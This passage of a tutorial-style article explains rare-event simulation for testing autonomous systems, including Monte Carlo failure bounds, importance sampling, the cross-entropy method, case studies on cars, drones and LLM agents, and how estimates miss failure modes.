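# Rare-event simulation and failure search in learned simulators

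## What is a rare failure, and what is a learned simulator?

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to count by plain repetition. Engineers who test self-driving cars, walking robots, aircraft and, more recently, AI agents that operate software use it to estimate how often a system will fail. Failure search, a related set of methods, looks for particular cases in which the system fails. Both need a simulator that can run the system many times. People used to write these simulators by hand, as physics engines or traffic rules, but increasingly they train them on recorded data. A learned simulator is one with at least one part fitted to data.

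Developers need a learned simulator when they have a new system, plenty of records from older ones, and no safe way to try the new one thousands of times. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at OpenAI. Before releasing a language model that edits files and sends network requests, the company wants to know how often the model would leak sensitive information or make damaging changes. Testing the unreleased model on live systems could cause those same harms.

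Records of an old system are only partly useful for testing a new one. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. That works for a single reply. But an agent's task can run to hundreds of tool calls, and once the new model makes a call that the old one never made, the record doesn't contain the result. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), off-policy evaluation, which scores a new system on an old system's logs, can help to choose between candidates but cannot validate behaviour that the logs do not cover. A simulator fills this gap by generating the world's response to the new system's actions.

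### Policy, rollout, margin

The policy being tested is the rule that chooses the system's actions. It can be a neural network that turns camera images into steering, a language model that picks the next command, or a plain table. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) tested a collision-avoidance program for small drones that looks up its advice in a large precomputed table. A rollout is one run of the policy in a simulator from start to end.

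The variable x stands for all the conditions and disturbances that vary between rollouts and lie outside the policy's control, such as weather, starting positions, pushes and the behaviour of other people. In the drone tests, x was the sequence of pilot commands for turning rate, climb rate and forward acceleration at each moment. The nominal distribution p(x) gives the probability of each x in ordinary operation. Testers build it from expert judgement or data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

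The margin f(x) measures how close the rollout came to failure, with lower values for more dangerous runs. The rollout fails when f(x) is at or below a threshold γ. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the smallest time-to-collision between the test car and any other vehicle during the rollout as the margin. Lipkis and Agogino counted a failure whenever two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically at the same moment. A margin that fits this rule is the smallest value, over the whole flight, of the larger of (horizontal distance)/50 and (vertical distance)/15. This margin is at or below 1 exactly when a near-collision occurs, so γ = 1.

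With these pieces the failure probability is

p_fail = P( f(X) ≤ γ ), where X is a random draw from p(x).

The formula treats f(x) as a definite number, so x has to contain all the randomness in the rollout. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) instead uses x only for the starting conditions that a tester can set, and puts the remaining randomness into a second variable that the tester neither sees nor controls, so the same x can fail on one run and pass on another.

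p_fail depends as much on the nominal distribution and the simulator as on the policy. The same car has different failure probabilities in Californian and Norwegian weather. O'Kelly and colleagues note that p_fail is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the distribution of road conditions and other drivers' behaviour.

### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious way to estimate p_fail is plain Monte Carlo, which draws N conditions from p(x), runs the policy once under each, and divides the number of failures by N. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. The number of failures has mean Np, where p is short for p_fail, and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)). The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the mean, √((1−p)/(Np)), which is about 1/√(Np) for small p.

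Since Np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures occur and hardly at all on the number of safe runs. A relative error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, which at p = 10⁻⁶ means 100 million rollouts. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of rollouts needed for the same precision, so the estimate takes more computation as the policy improves. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in robotics, where a fixed number of randomly drawn disturbances finds fewer of the remaining failures as a policy improves.

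Running 100 million rollouts is practical in the lightest simulators. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists GPUDrive, a traffic simulator that tracks only the positions and motions of vehicles and computes more than a million steps per second. A nine-second scene at ten steps per second has 90 steps, so 100 million scenes would take two and a half hours at a million steps per second, not counting the time needed to run the policy. At 2,000 steps per second, roughly the speed of an older tool in the same list, they would take 52 days.

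*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 324,000 generated segments, a very large collection for simulators that generate video. A complete robot task takes 20 to 30 segments, so this amounts to only 11,000 to 16,000 full rollouts. On physical robots, 2,500 rollouts take 100 hours of human labour, according to earlier work that the paper cites. At that rate, 100 million rollouts would take four million hours.

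Testers often see no failures at all, but a clean record still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) sets out the calculation. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n clean rollouts is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure probability were above 3/n, n clean rollouts would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound. A million clean rollouts give an upper bound of three failures per million, and it takes three million to support the claim that p is below one in a million.

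Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied rare failures in a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would have required about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took. The same problem arises at a larger scale with language models, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

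The problem is worse for cars, because the accidents that matter most are so rare. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, use New York's taxi fleet as a benchmark. The fleet drove about 941 million miles a year and, in 2015, had seven crashes with a death or serious injury, or one per 134 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless car would have to cover some 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it is at least as safe. Koopman and Wagner call their figures optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reports a total of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Miles driven by an older version of the software are evidence about a new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

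The same assumptions apply to simulated runs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives such bounds for robots, assuming that the rollouts are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that the simulator models the uncertainties that matter as random variables. Observing no failures in a simulator bounds the failure probability only in that simulator. Importance sampling, which deliberately samples dangerous conditions and then reweights the results, can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed, but its estimates still apply only to that simulator.

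### What a simulator can learn from data

A hand-written physics engine such as MuJoCo, a standard tool in robotics, computes motion from equations. Its developers decide how bodies collide and how joints limit movement, and the user supplies masses, lengths and friction coefficients. When the engine is wrong, someone can usually find the reason, such as a friction value that is too high. It is weak at simulating cloth, fluids and messy contact and at producing realistic images, and building an accurate copy of each new scene takes a lot of work. These weaknesses are the main reason to learn some or all of the simulator from data instead.

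*State dynamics.* The most direct replacement is a network that predicts the system's next state from its recent ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines such a model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The model describes the robot's state with 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The network takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts how the state will change over the next fiftieth of a second. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, and this repeats for a hundred steps or more.

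A physics engine also steps forward from its own output, but its equations make the motion obey the laws of mechanics at each step. The network has no such constraint, and small errors can compound. Singh found that models trained only to predict one step ahead had lower one-step error than models trained on their own multi-step predictions, but 2.6 times the error after two seconds. In this system, a second network also determines when the robot has fallen, and the 200 seconds of walking that the system's makers released contain no falls to learn from.

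A driving simulator can keep hand-written vehicle physics and learn only how other people drive. The alternatives are to replay recorded traffic, which does not react when the test car does something new, or to write rules for following and braking. O'Kelly and colleagues trained networks to imitate drivers in highway recordings. They fitted a distribution of driving styles, so each rollout could draw a different set of drivers, and that set became part of x. Later traffic models train on far more data. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses more than 480,000 recorded nine-second scenes, about 1,200 hours in total.

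A physics engine has no counterpart to this part of the simulator, since no equation determines what a driver will do. The 2026 traffic survey warns that models that predict recorded traffic very accurately can still behave unsafely or unrealistically once they have to react to a test car. Researchers therefore also count how often the simulated drivers collide, leave the road or run a light. These counts matter for a failure test because a simulated driver who crashes too readily will cause accidents that have nothing to do with the policy.

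A world model predicts future observations, often as video, from the present observation and the actions taken. In the loop Ma and colleagues describe for a robot arm, the policy chooses an action from an image, the world model generates the next stretch of video to match that action, and the policy then acts on the generated images. Waymo's world model, adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces camera images and lidar (laser range) data. Its engineers can ask in words for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, or an elephant in the road. Waymo presented these scenes as samples, without measurements of how closely they match real ones.

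A physics engine stores the position of every object, so a distance or a time-to-collision can be computed directly. A video model outputs pictures, and any mass or friction it represents is somewhere in its weights. A person or program therefore has to watch each rollout and decide whether a failure occurred, such as a cup falling. Ma and colleagues used three human annotators per rollout. This judging adds to the work of simulation, and any mistakes in it carry over into the failure count.

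*Software tools.* When the policy is a language model that works on a computer, its surroundings are file systems, databases and web services. A second language model can simulate these by writing the replies that the tools would have returned. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model then guessed which of two endings was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a strong result for typical replies, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, which make up little of such a test.

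The hand-written counterpart to a language model that simulates a tool is the tool itself, running in an isolated copy. Real software keeps its state exactly, so a deleted file stays deleted, whereas a language model has to work out from the text so far that the file is gone. Graders in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains language models to simulate tools, therefore check whether replies agree with earlier tool state and handle empty results and errors properly, as well as whether each reply is correct. Williams and colleagues avoid part of the problem by letting the simulating model actually run any command that needs no outside connection.

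### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Testers use any of these simulators for either falsification or probability estimation. Falsification is the search for any x with f(x) ≤ γ. One example is enough, and the search doesn't require the nominal distribution. In probability estimation, the goal is to estimate p_fail, and a single example is almost no help. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the two as separate topics. Corso and colleagues place a third task between them, finding the most probable failure, which requires p(x) but produces one case and no failure rate.

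A result from Uesato and colleagues illustrates the difference between finding failures and estimating how often they occur. If a tester knew the chance that the policy fails from each starting condition, the quickest way to produce a failure would be to run the worst condition repeatedly. The tester could not learn from those runs how often the policy fails in ordinary use, because they all use the same condition, which may almost never occur.

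Testers need a reference environment, either reality or a physics simulator they trust, to check both the failures a search finds and the failure rates they estimate. A failure found in the learned simulator is spurious if the policy does not also fail under the same conditions in the reference environment. The opposite error is a missed failure, which occurs when the policy fails in the reference environment but the simulator shows the same conditions as safe. To check an estimated rate, testers compare p_fail in the simulator with the frequency of failure in the reference environment.

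A simulator can get the failure rate right and the individual failures wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a real car leaves the road ten times in a million trips, always in tight bends. A simulator might also show ten failures in a million trips, but all on wet roads where the real car would not fail. Its failure rate is correct, but every failure found in it is spurious and it misses every real one. Another simulator might reproduce each failure faithfully but generate tight bends ten times too often. Every failure that a search finds in it is real, but its failure rate is ten times too high.

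Something similar to the first case, but milder, occurs in practice. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares robot rollouts in video world models with reference executions of the same policies. Some models whose success rates tracked the reference well still misrepresented which failures occurred, or at what stage of the task.

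## How can a few hundred simulated runs measure a one-in-a-million failure?

Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate with fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo. It draws the conditions from a second distribution in which failures are common, then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change.

Suppose that ten independent random pushes, x₁ to x₁₀, act on a robot during each rollout, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot falls if their sum S exceeds 15, so the margin is f(x) = 15 − S, with threshold γ = 0. S is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.16. A sum of 15 is 4.74 standard deviations above the mean, which gives p_fail ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 95 million rollouts to estimate p_fail with 10% relative error.

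### Drawing from another distribution and correcting for it

To write p_fail as an integral, let 1[f(x) ≤ γ] equal 1 when the rollout fails and 0 when it does not. Then

p_fail = ∫ 1[f(x) ≤ γ] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[f(x) ≤ γ] · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) dx.

The second step only multiplies and divides by q(x), the proposal distribution, which the tester is free to choose. But it changes the meaning of the integral. The first form is an average over conditions drawn from p, and the second is an average over conditions drawn from q, with each failure counted p(x)/q(x) times. This ratio is the importance weight w(x). A tester who draws N conditions x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ from q and runs the policy once under each can therefore estimate

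p̂ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ γ] · w(x⁽ᵏ⁾).

If the proposal q makes a failure a thousand times more common than it is in ordinary operation, p, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p. But if q hardly ever produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually leave that kind out.

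In the example, a simple proposal keeps each push normal with standard deviation 1 but moves its mean from 0 to some value μ. The density of a push is proportional to exp(−xᵢ²/2) under p and to exp(−(xᵢ−μ)²/2) under q, so the ratio for one push is exp(−μxᵢ + μ²/2). Multiplying the ten ratios gives

w(x) = exp(−μS + 5μ²).

With μ = 1.5, the weight is exp(11.25 − 1.5S). The sum S now has mean 15, so half of all rollouts fail. Suppose five rollouts have sums of 11.2, 16.1, 14.0, 17.5 and 15.3. The first and third are safe and contribute zero. The other three have weights of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, and dividing their total by five gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. This is about twice the true value, but five plain Monte Carlo rollouts would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

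The value 1.5 was chosen because the most probable way for ten pushes to add up to 15 is for each to equal 1.5. Any uneven split needs at least one larger, much less likely push. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, call such a point a dominating point, roughly the most likely way for the rare event to happen in its neighbourhood. They advise centring the proposal there or, if there are several such points, using a mixture with one component at each.

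The spread of the estimate depends on the weights. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/N) · ( E_q[ 1[f(x) ≤ γ] · w(x)² ] − p_fail² ),

where E_q is the average over draws from q. In the example the average of the squared weights has an exact formula, exp(10μ²) · P(Z > (15 + 10μ)/√10), where Z is a standard normal variable. For μ = 1.5 it comes to 7.04 × 10⁻¹², which is 6.4 times p_fail². Subtracting 1 and dividing by N gives the squared relative error, 5.4/N. Setting this equal to 0.1² gives N ≈ 540. For plain Monte Carlo the squared relative error is about 950,000/N, hence the 95 million.

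The same formula gives the cost of other shifts:

| Mean of each push under q | Share of rollouts that fail | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | about 1 in 950,000 | 95 million |
| 1 | 5.7% | 2,600 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 540 |
| 2 | 94% | 1,800 |
| 3 | all but about 1 in 950,000 | 33 million |

In the last row, the proposal has a mean of 3 and practically every rollout fails, yet the estimate takes almost as much simulation as plain Monte Carlo. Nearly all failures in ordinary operation have sums just above 15, with an average of 15.6. A proposal centred on 30 almost never produces such a sum, and when it does, the weight is close to 1, about a million times the failure probability being estimated. The number of failures a proposal generates is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its estimate, which depends on whether the proposal generates the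 same failures, in the same proportions, as ordinary operation does.

### The ideal proposal and the cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal follows from this. It is the nominal distribution restricted to failures,

q*(x) = p(x)/p_fail if f(x) ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise.

Every draw from q* is a failure with the same weight, p(x)/q*(x) = p_fail, so the variance is zero and a single rollout would give the exact answer. Testers can't use q* directly, because its formula contains p_fail, the number they are trying to find, and because they would need to know in advance which conditions lead to failure. But q* can serve as a target, and the cross-entropy method approaches it step by step.

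Reuven Rubinstein introduced the method around 1999 for computing very small probabilities. The description here follows Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*. The tester first picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and then looks for the member of the family closest to q*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

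D(q*, q) = ∫ q*(x) · ln( q*(x)/q(x) ) dx.

This is the average, over failures as they occur in ordinary operation, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under q* to their probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and large when q gives very little probability to conditions that are common under q*. The only part that depends on q is the average of −ln q(x) over failures, the cross-entropy that gives the method its name.

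Minimising the cross-entropy means fitting q to the failures by maximum likelihood, which is to choose the q under which they would have been most probable. Kroese and colleagues point out that this fit often has a simple formula, whereas minimising the variance of the estimate directly is generally hard. For normal distributions with adjustable means, the best mean for each push is the average of that push over the failures, with each failure weighted by w(x).

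A difficulty remains, since at the start there are no failures to fit. The method gets around this with an easier threshold that it tightens in each round:

1. Draw N conditions from the current proposal, which in the first round is p itself, and run the policy under each.
2. Rank the rollouts by margin and take the worst fraction ρ, usually between 1% and 20%. The margin at the edge of this group becomes the interim threshold. If it is already at or below γ, use γ.
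3. Compute the importance weight of each rollout in the group, relative to the nominal distribution.
4. Refit the proposal to the group by minimising the KL divergence, which for normal distributions means taking the weighted averages.
5. If the interim threshold was still above γ, return to the first step with the new proposal.
6. Once the threshold has reached γ, draw a fresh set of rollouts from the final proposal and compute p̂ from those alone.

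The example uses ρ = 10%. The figures below are what very large rounds would give, and estimates from a round of 1,000 rollouts would scatter around them.

In the first round, the pushes are drawn from the nominal distribution p, so all weights equal 1. The worst tenth of the rollouts have sums above 4.05. That cutoff corresponds to a margin of 10.95, which is far short of a fall. The sums in this group average 5.55, or 0.555 per push, so 0.555 becomes the proposal's new mean.

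In the second round the sums centre on 5.55, and the worst tenth lie above 9.60. The weights now matter. They are exp(−0.555S + 1.54), so a rollout with a sum of 10 counts about three times as much as one with a sum of 12. The weighted average over the worst tenth is 1.049 per push. Without weights it would be 1.11, because the shifted proposal generates too many of the larger sums. This error is small, but it would build up over later rounds. In the fourth round an unweighted fit would give 1.76 instead of 1.56, and repeating it would push the mean further out, towards the shifts in the last rows of the earlier table, which need more runs.

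| Round | Mean used for sampling | Worst tenth have sums above | Refitted mean | Share of rollouts that fail under the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.05 | 0.555 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 0.555 | 9.60 | 1.049 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.049 | 14.54 | 1.518 | 52% |
| 4 | 1.518 | 15 (the real threshold) | 1.562 | 58% |

The final mean of 1.562 is the average push in a real failure. Like 1.5, it needs about 540 rollouts, but finding it took four rounds of 1,000, bringing the total to about 4,500. The few hundred rollouts in the heading are therefore enough only if the tester already knows a good proposal. Otherwise, a few thousand is more realistic. Both are a tiny fraction of 95 million.

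In an example whose answer is harder to guess, Kroese and colleagues estimate the probability that a project takes longer than 20 time units. The project has ten activities with random durations averaging 1, and some must wait for others. Five rounds of 100,000 simulated projects raised the interim threshold from 7.05 to 20. A final million simulations gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of about 2%, while a million plain simulations gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 60%.

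The fitted means also show which activities matter. The method raised the average duration of three activities to about 4 because they sit where the long chains of work meet. It left another almost unchanged at 1.2 because that one belongs only to a short chain that seldom causes a delay. The simulation had no prior information about which activities mattered, and the fit identified them from the worst runs.

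### Aircraft and cars

Aviation was ready for importance sampling early because its engineers had already estimated a nominal distribution. Lincoln Laboratory (2008) used radar data and Bayesian statistics to estimate a probability distribution over encounters between aircraft, then sampled from it to estimate collision risk. According to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), testers now use such models to generate encounters that are more likely to end in a near mid-air collision, then reweight the results. Because a good proposal distribution is difficult to choose by hand, they adapt it over several rounds with the cross-entropy method. According to Corso and colleagues, Kim and Kochenderfer applied this method to aircraft collision avoidance in 2016.

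A small set of numbers, such as speeds, climb rates and miss distances, describes most of what can go wrong in an aircraft encounter. Road traffic is harder to describe this way because the other drivers react. Earlier work on cars had used the cross-entropy method for simple lane changes and car-following. O'Kelly and colleagues were the first to try it at scale in a driving simulator whose other drivers were modeled from data.

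Their test put the test car and five others on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California. The networks driving the other five had learned from recordings of the same road through generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving, and another, the driver, is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its driving as recorded. To get a distribution of driving styles, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the 404 last-layer weights of several such drivers. These weights and the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds together made up x, which had about 500 dimensions.

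This design provided an explicit formula for p(x), which importance sampling requires. The weight p(x)/q(x) depends on the density of every sampled condition under both distributions, so a simulator that produces random traffic but cannot compute how probable each sample was would not be enough. Each simulated driver still chose its steering and throttle partly at random, and x did not include that randomness. This does not bias the average, because the proposal leaves that part of the simulation unchanged.

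The researchers also limited the search. The mean of each of the 404 driver-network weights could move by at most 0.01 from its nominal value, and the spread of the weights could not change. The distributions of positions, angles and speeds could change shape only within a set range. These limits were needed partly because the importance weight is a product of factors from every dimension, and with 500 dimensions it can easily become extremely large or small. They were also meant to keep the driving realistic, since a driver network whose weights have moved far from the fitted ones may no longer drive like a person.

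They tested two policies. The first steered by lidar. The second used a camera network that turned rendered images into steering, and its simulations ran about 15 times slower. For the lidar policy, they ran 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts with ρ = 1%, moving the proposal 80% of the way to the new fit each time, and kept the proposal from the round with the worst rollouts. They then drew 100,000 fresh rollouts for the estimate. Because the camera policy was slower to simulate, they ran only 20 rounds of 1,000 rollouts for it and used 50,000 rollouts for the final estimate.

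The table gives the estimated number of failures per 100,000 rollouts, with standard errors, at several time-to-collision thresholds. "Plain" is plain Monte Carlo with the same number of final rollouts. The reference column comes from a much larger plain run of 1.3 million rollouts, which is available only for the lidar policy.

| Policy and threshold γ | Reference | Plain | Cross-entropy proposal |
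|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
| Lidar, 0.15 s | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
| Lidar, 0.20 s | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | none | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 |
| Camera, 0.23 s | none | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | none | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 |
| Camera, 0.25 s | none | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 |

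O'Kelly and colleagues report that the fitted proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous rollouts as plain sampling, with the largest gains at the rarest thresholds. The gain in precision was smaller. For the lidar policy, the standard errors in the table imply that the proposal cut the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the strictest threshold and 4.4 at the next. At 0.20 seconds, where about one rollout in 540 fails, it brought no improvement. These gains are far smaller than the factor of more than 100,000 in the ten-push example. One reason is probably that limits on the search kept the proposal near the nominal distribution. Another is that these events, with probabilities of one in 100,000 or higher, are much less rare than one in a million.

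These comparisons also leave out the rollouts used for fitting. For the lidar policy, fitting took 500,000 rollouts, five times the number used for the estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 0.45 per 100,000 at the strictest threshold, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The method was therefore less efficient than plain sampling for this policy, although the fitting runs also served to choose its settings, which were reused for the camera policy without further tuning. Fitting for the camera policy took only 20,000 rollouts. Plain sampling with all 70,000 would have had a standard error of 3 to 4 per 100,000 at the strictest threshold, against 1.8 for the fitted proposal. The method was therefore more efficient for the camera policy, whose rollouts each took the most compute.

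The estimates may be less accurate than their standard errors suggest. For the lidar policy, the weighted estimate at 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors below the reference. For the camera policy, the weighted estimate is below the plain estimate at every threshold, in one case by more than half. The paper calls the cross-entropy estimates for this policy better calibrated, but without a larger reference run, readers can't tell which estimates are closer to the true values. The thresholds overlap, so the four low values are not independent evidence. Still, one would expect low estimates from a proposal that rarely samples some kinds of failure.

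The fitted proposal is easier to interpret. It started the other cars in positions that boxed in the test car, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It halved the variance of the starting conditions, concentrating on a narrow set of bad arrangements. It also shifted the driving styles towards more frequent lane changes and hard braking. An engineer can see from these changes how the policy gets into dangerous situations, and can rank the dangerous rollouts by their nominal probability to decide which to deal with first.

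One of the findings, though, came from how the margin was defined. Time-to-collision was measured from the centre of the test car, which is closer to its sides than to its front or back. Sideswipes therefore got lower values than front or rear collisions, and many of the rarest events were sideswipes. For the same reason, the threshold does not separate crashes from near misses. The example videos published with the paper include a crash with a minimum time-to-collision of 0.56 seconds, which none of the thresholds would count, and a rollout without a crash at 0.23 seconds, which some of them would. The numbers in the table are probabilities of very close encounters, not accident rates.

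### Recent applications

More recent work has focused on the choice of proposal family, since a simple family may not be able to get close to q*. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) combine the cross-entropy method with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a reversible mapping between a complicated distribution and a simple one, usually a standard normal. They trained flows on the outcomes of simulated runs of a wheeled robot, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 with an automatic system that pulls it out of a dive. They then ran the cross-entropy method in the simple distribution's space and mapped the samples back through the flow.

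A million or more plain simulations of each system had already shown failure rates between 0.4% and 0.7%. In the simple space, the cross-entropy estimate was 46% too high for the robot, 4% too low for the racing car and 61% too low for the F-16. Applied directly to the outcomes, the same method gave estimates more than 90% too low for the first two and found almost none of the F-16's failures. The flow clearly helped, but at these failure rates the method had no advantage over plain simulation. The F-16 estimate took 400,000 samples, and the same number of plain draws would have contained about 1,700 failures and had a relative error of 2.4%. The experiment tests whether the method can handle complicated distributions, but not how well it would work at one in a million, where the plain estimate would no longer be available as a check.

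Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, wanted a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability as well as an estimate. Large weights get in the way of such a guarantee, so they mixed some of the nominal distribution into the proposal:

q(x) = α · s(x) + (1 − α) · p(x),

where s(x) is a distribution concentrated on the region where failures seem likely. Since q(x) is always at least (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They located the failure region by running the simulator at chosen starting points and training a statistical model to predict which others would fail.

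One test was a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another car, with a true failure probability of 0.85%. The gap between their upper bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain sampling. The improvement was slight for a simulated quadrotor, where a million rollouts gave a bound of 1.38%, against 1.43% from plain sampling and a reference value of 1.37%. The model of the failure region was inaccurate there and missed some failures, so they used it for only 15% of the draws (α = 0.15).

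One term in their bound is 7·ln(2/β)/(3(N−1)) multiplied by the largest possible weight, where 1 − β is the confidence level. This term does not shrink when the proposal improves, because the proof has to allow for failures anywhere, including places where the tester did not expect any. At 95% confidence and α = 0.15 it is about 10/N. So even if the proposal targeted the failure region perfectly, a bound of this kind would need about ten million rollouts to reach one in a million. By the 3/n rule, three million plain rollouts with no failures would be enough. The 540 rollouts in the ten-push example are sufficient only because the tester knows in advance that every fall comes from a large sum.

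## How can the estimate go wrong when the simulator is right?

Even in a perfect simulator, importance sampling can produce a failure probability that is far too low, with a small standard error. The main cause is a proposal that covers only some of the failure modes, which are distinct ways of failing, each with its own region in the space of conditions. For example, a robot that can fall to the left or to the right has at least two failure modes.

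### A missed failure mode

Suppose the robot in the ten-push example falls when the sum S of the pushes is above 15 and also when it is below −15, so that the margin is f(x) = 15 − |S|. The two kinds of fall are equally likely, so p_fail doubles to 2.10 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about the upper kind keeps the proposal that gives each push a mean of 1.5 and runs 540 rollouts. About half end in a fall, all with sums above 15. The estimate comes out near 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of about 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, which puts it about ten standard errors below the true value.

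The method is still right on average, but that doesn't help the tester. Under this proposal, a sum below −15 occurs about once in 10²¹ rollouts, and its weight would be at least exp(33.75), or 4.5 × 10¹⁴. If the tester could repeat the experiment often enough, a few very large estimates would raise the average to the correct value.

The standard error doesn't reveal the problem because the tester computes it from the same rollouts, and none of them included a fall below −15. In the exact variance formula, falls below −15 contribute 3 × 10⁹ to the average squared weight, and falls above 15 contribute 7 × 10⁻¹². By that formula, this proposal would need about 7 × 10²² rollouts for 10% relative error, while plain Monte Carlo needs 48 million.

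Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ. The ten pushes are the case γ = 4.74 and k = 1, once S is divided by its standard deviation. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the estimate approaches the probability of the upper tail alone, and the relative error computed from the sample almost always looks moderate.

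This happens with fitted proposals too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests the cross-entropy method on a simulated pendulum that a controller holds upright against random torques. The pendulum can fall either way, but the fitted proposal pushed it only one way. Over ten repetitions, the estimates averaged 54% too low, with a spread of only five percentage points.

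The cross-entropy method can lose a mode even though its first round samples from the nominal distribution, where both kinds of fall are equally likely. In the ten-push example, the worst rollouts of a very large first round would include equal numbers of high and low sums. A single normal distribution fitted to them would have a mean near zero, and the tester would notice that the interim threshold had stopped advancing. Small rounds are seldom so balanced. If a tester keeps the worst five rollouts of 100, all five sums have the same sign one time in 16, and a milder imbalance can be enough to shift the next proposal to one side. The worst rollouts from that proposal then all come from that side, and the other side never reappears.

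### Weights in many dimensions

A proposal that covers every failure mode can still give a poor estimate if x has many dimensions, because small mismatches multiply in the importance weight.

Sampling error alone shifts the fitted means away from their best values. A cross-entropy round that keeps 100 rollouts estimates each mean from 100 values, so each mean is off by about 0.1 standard deviations. If a disturbance has no effect on the failure, the error in its mean multiplies the average squared weight by exp(0.1²). The total factor is 1.1 for ten such disturbances, 2.7 for 100, and 22,000 for 1,000, which is twenty seconds of simulation at 50 disturbances a second.

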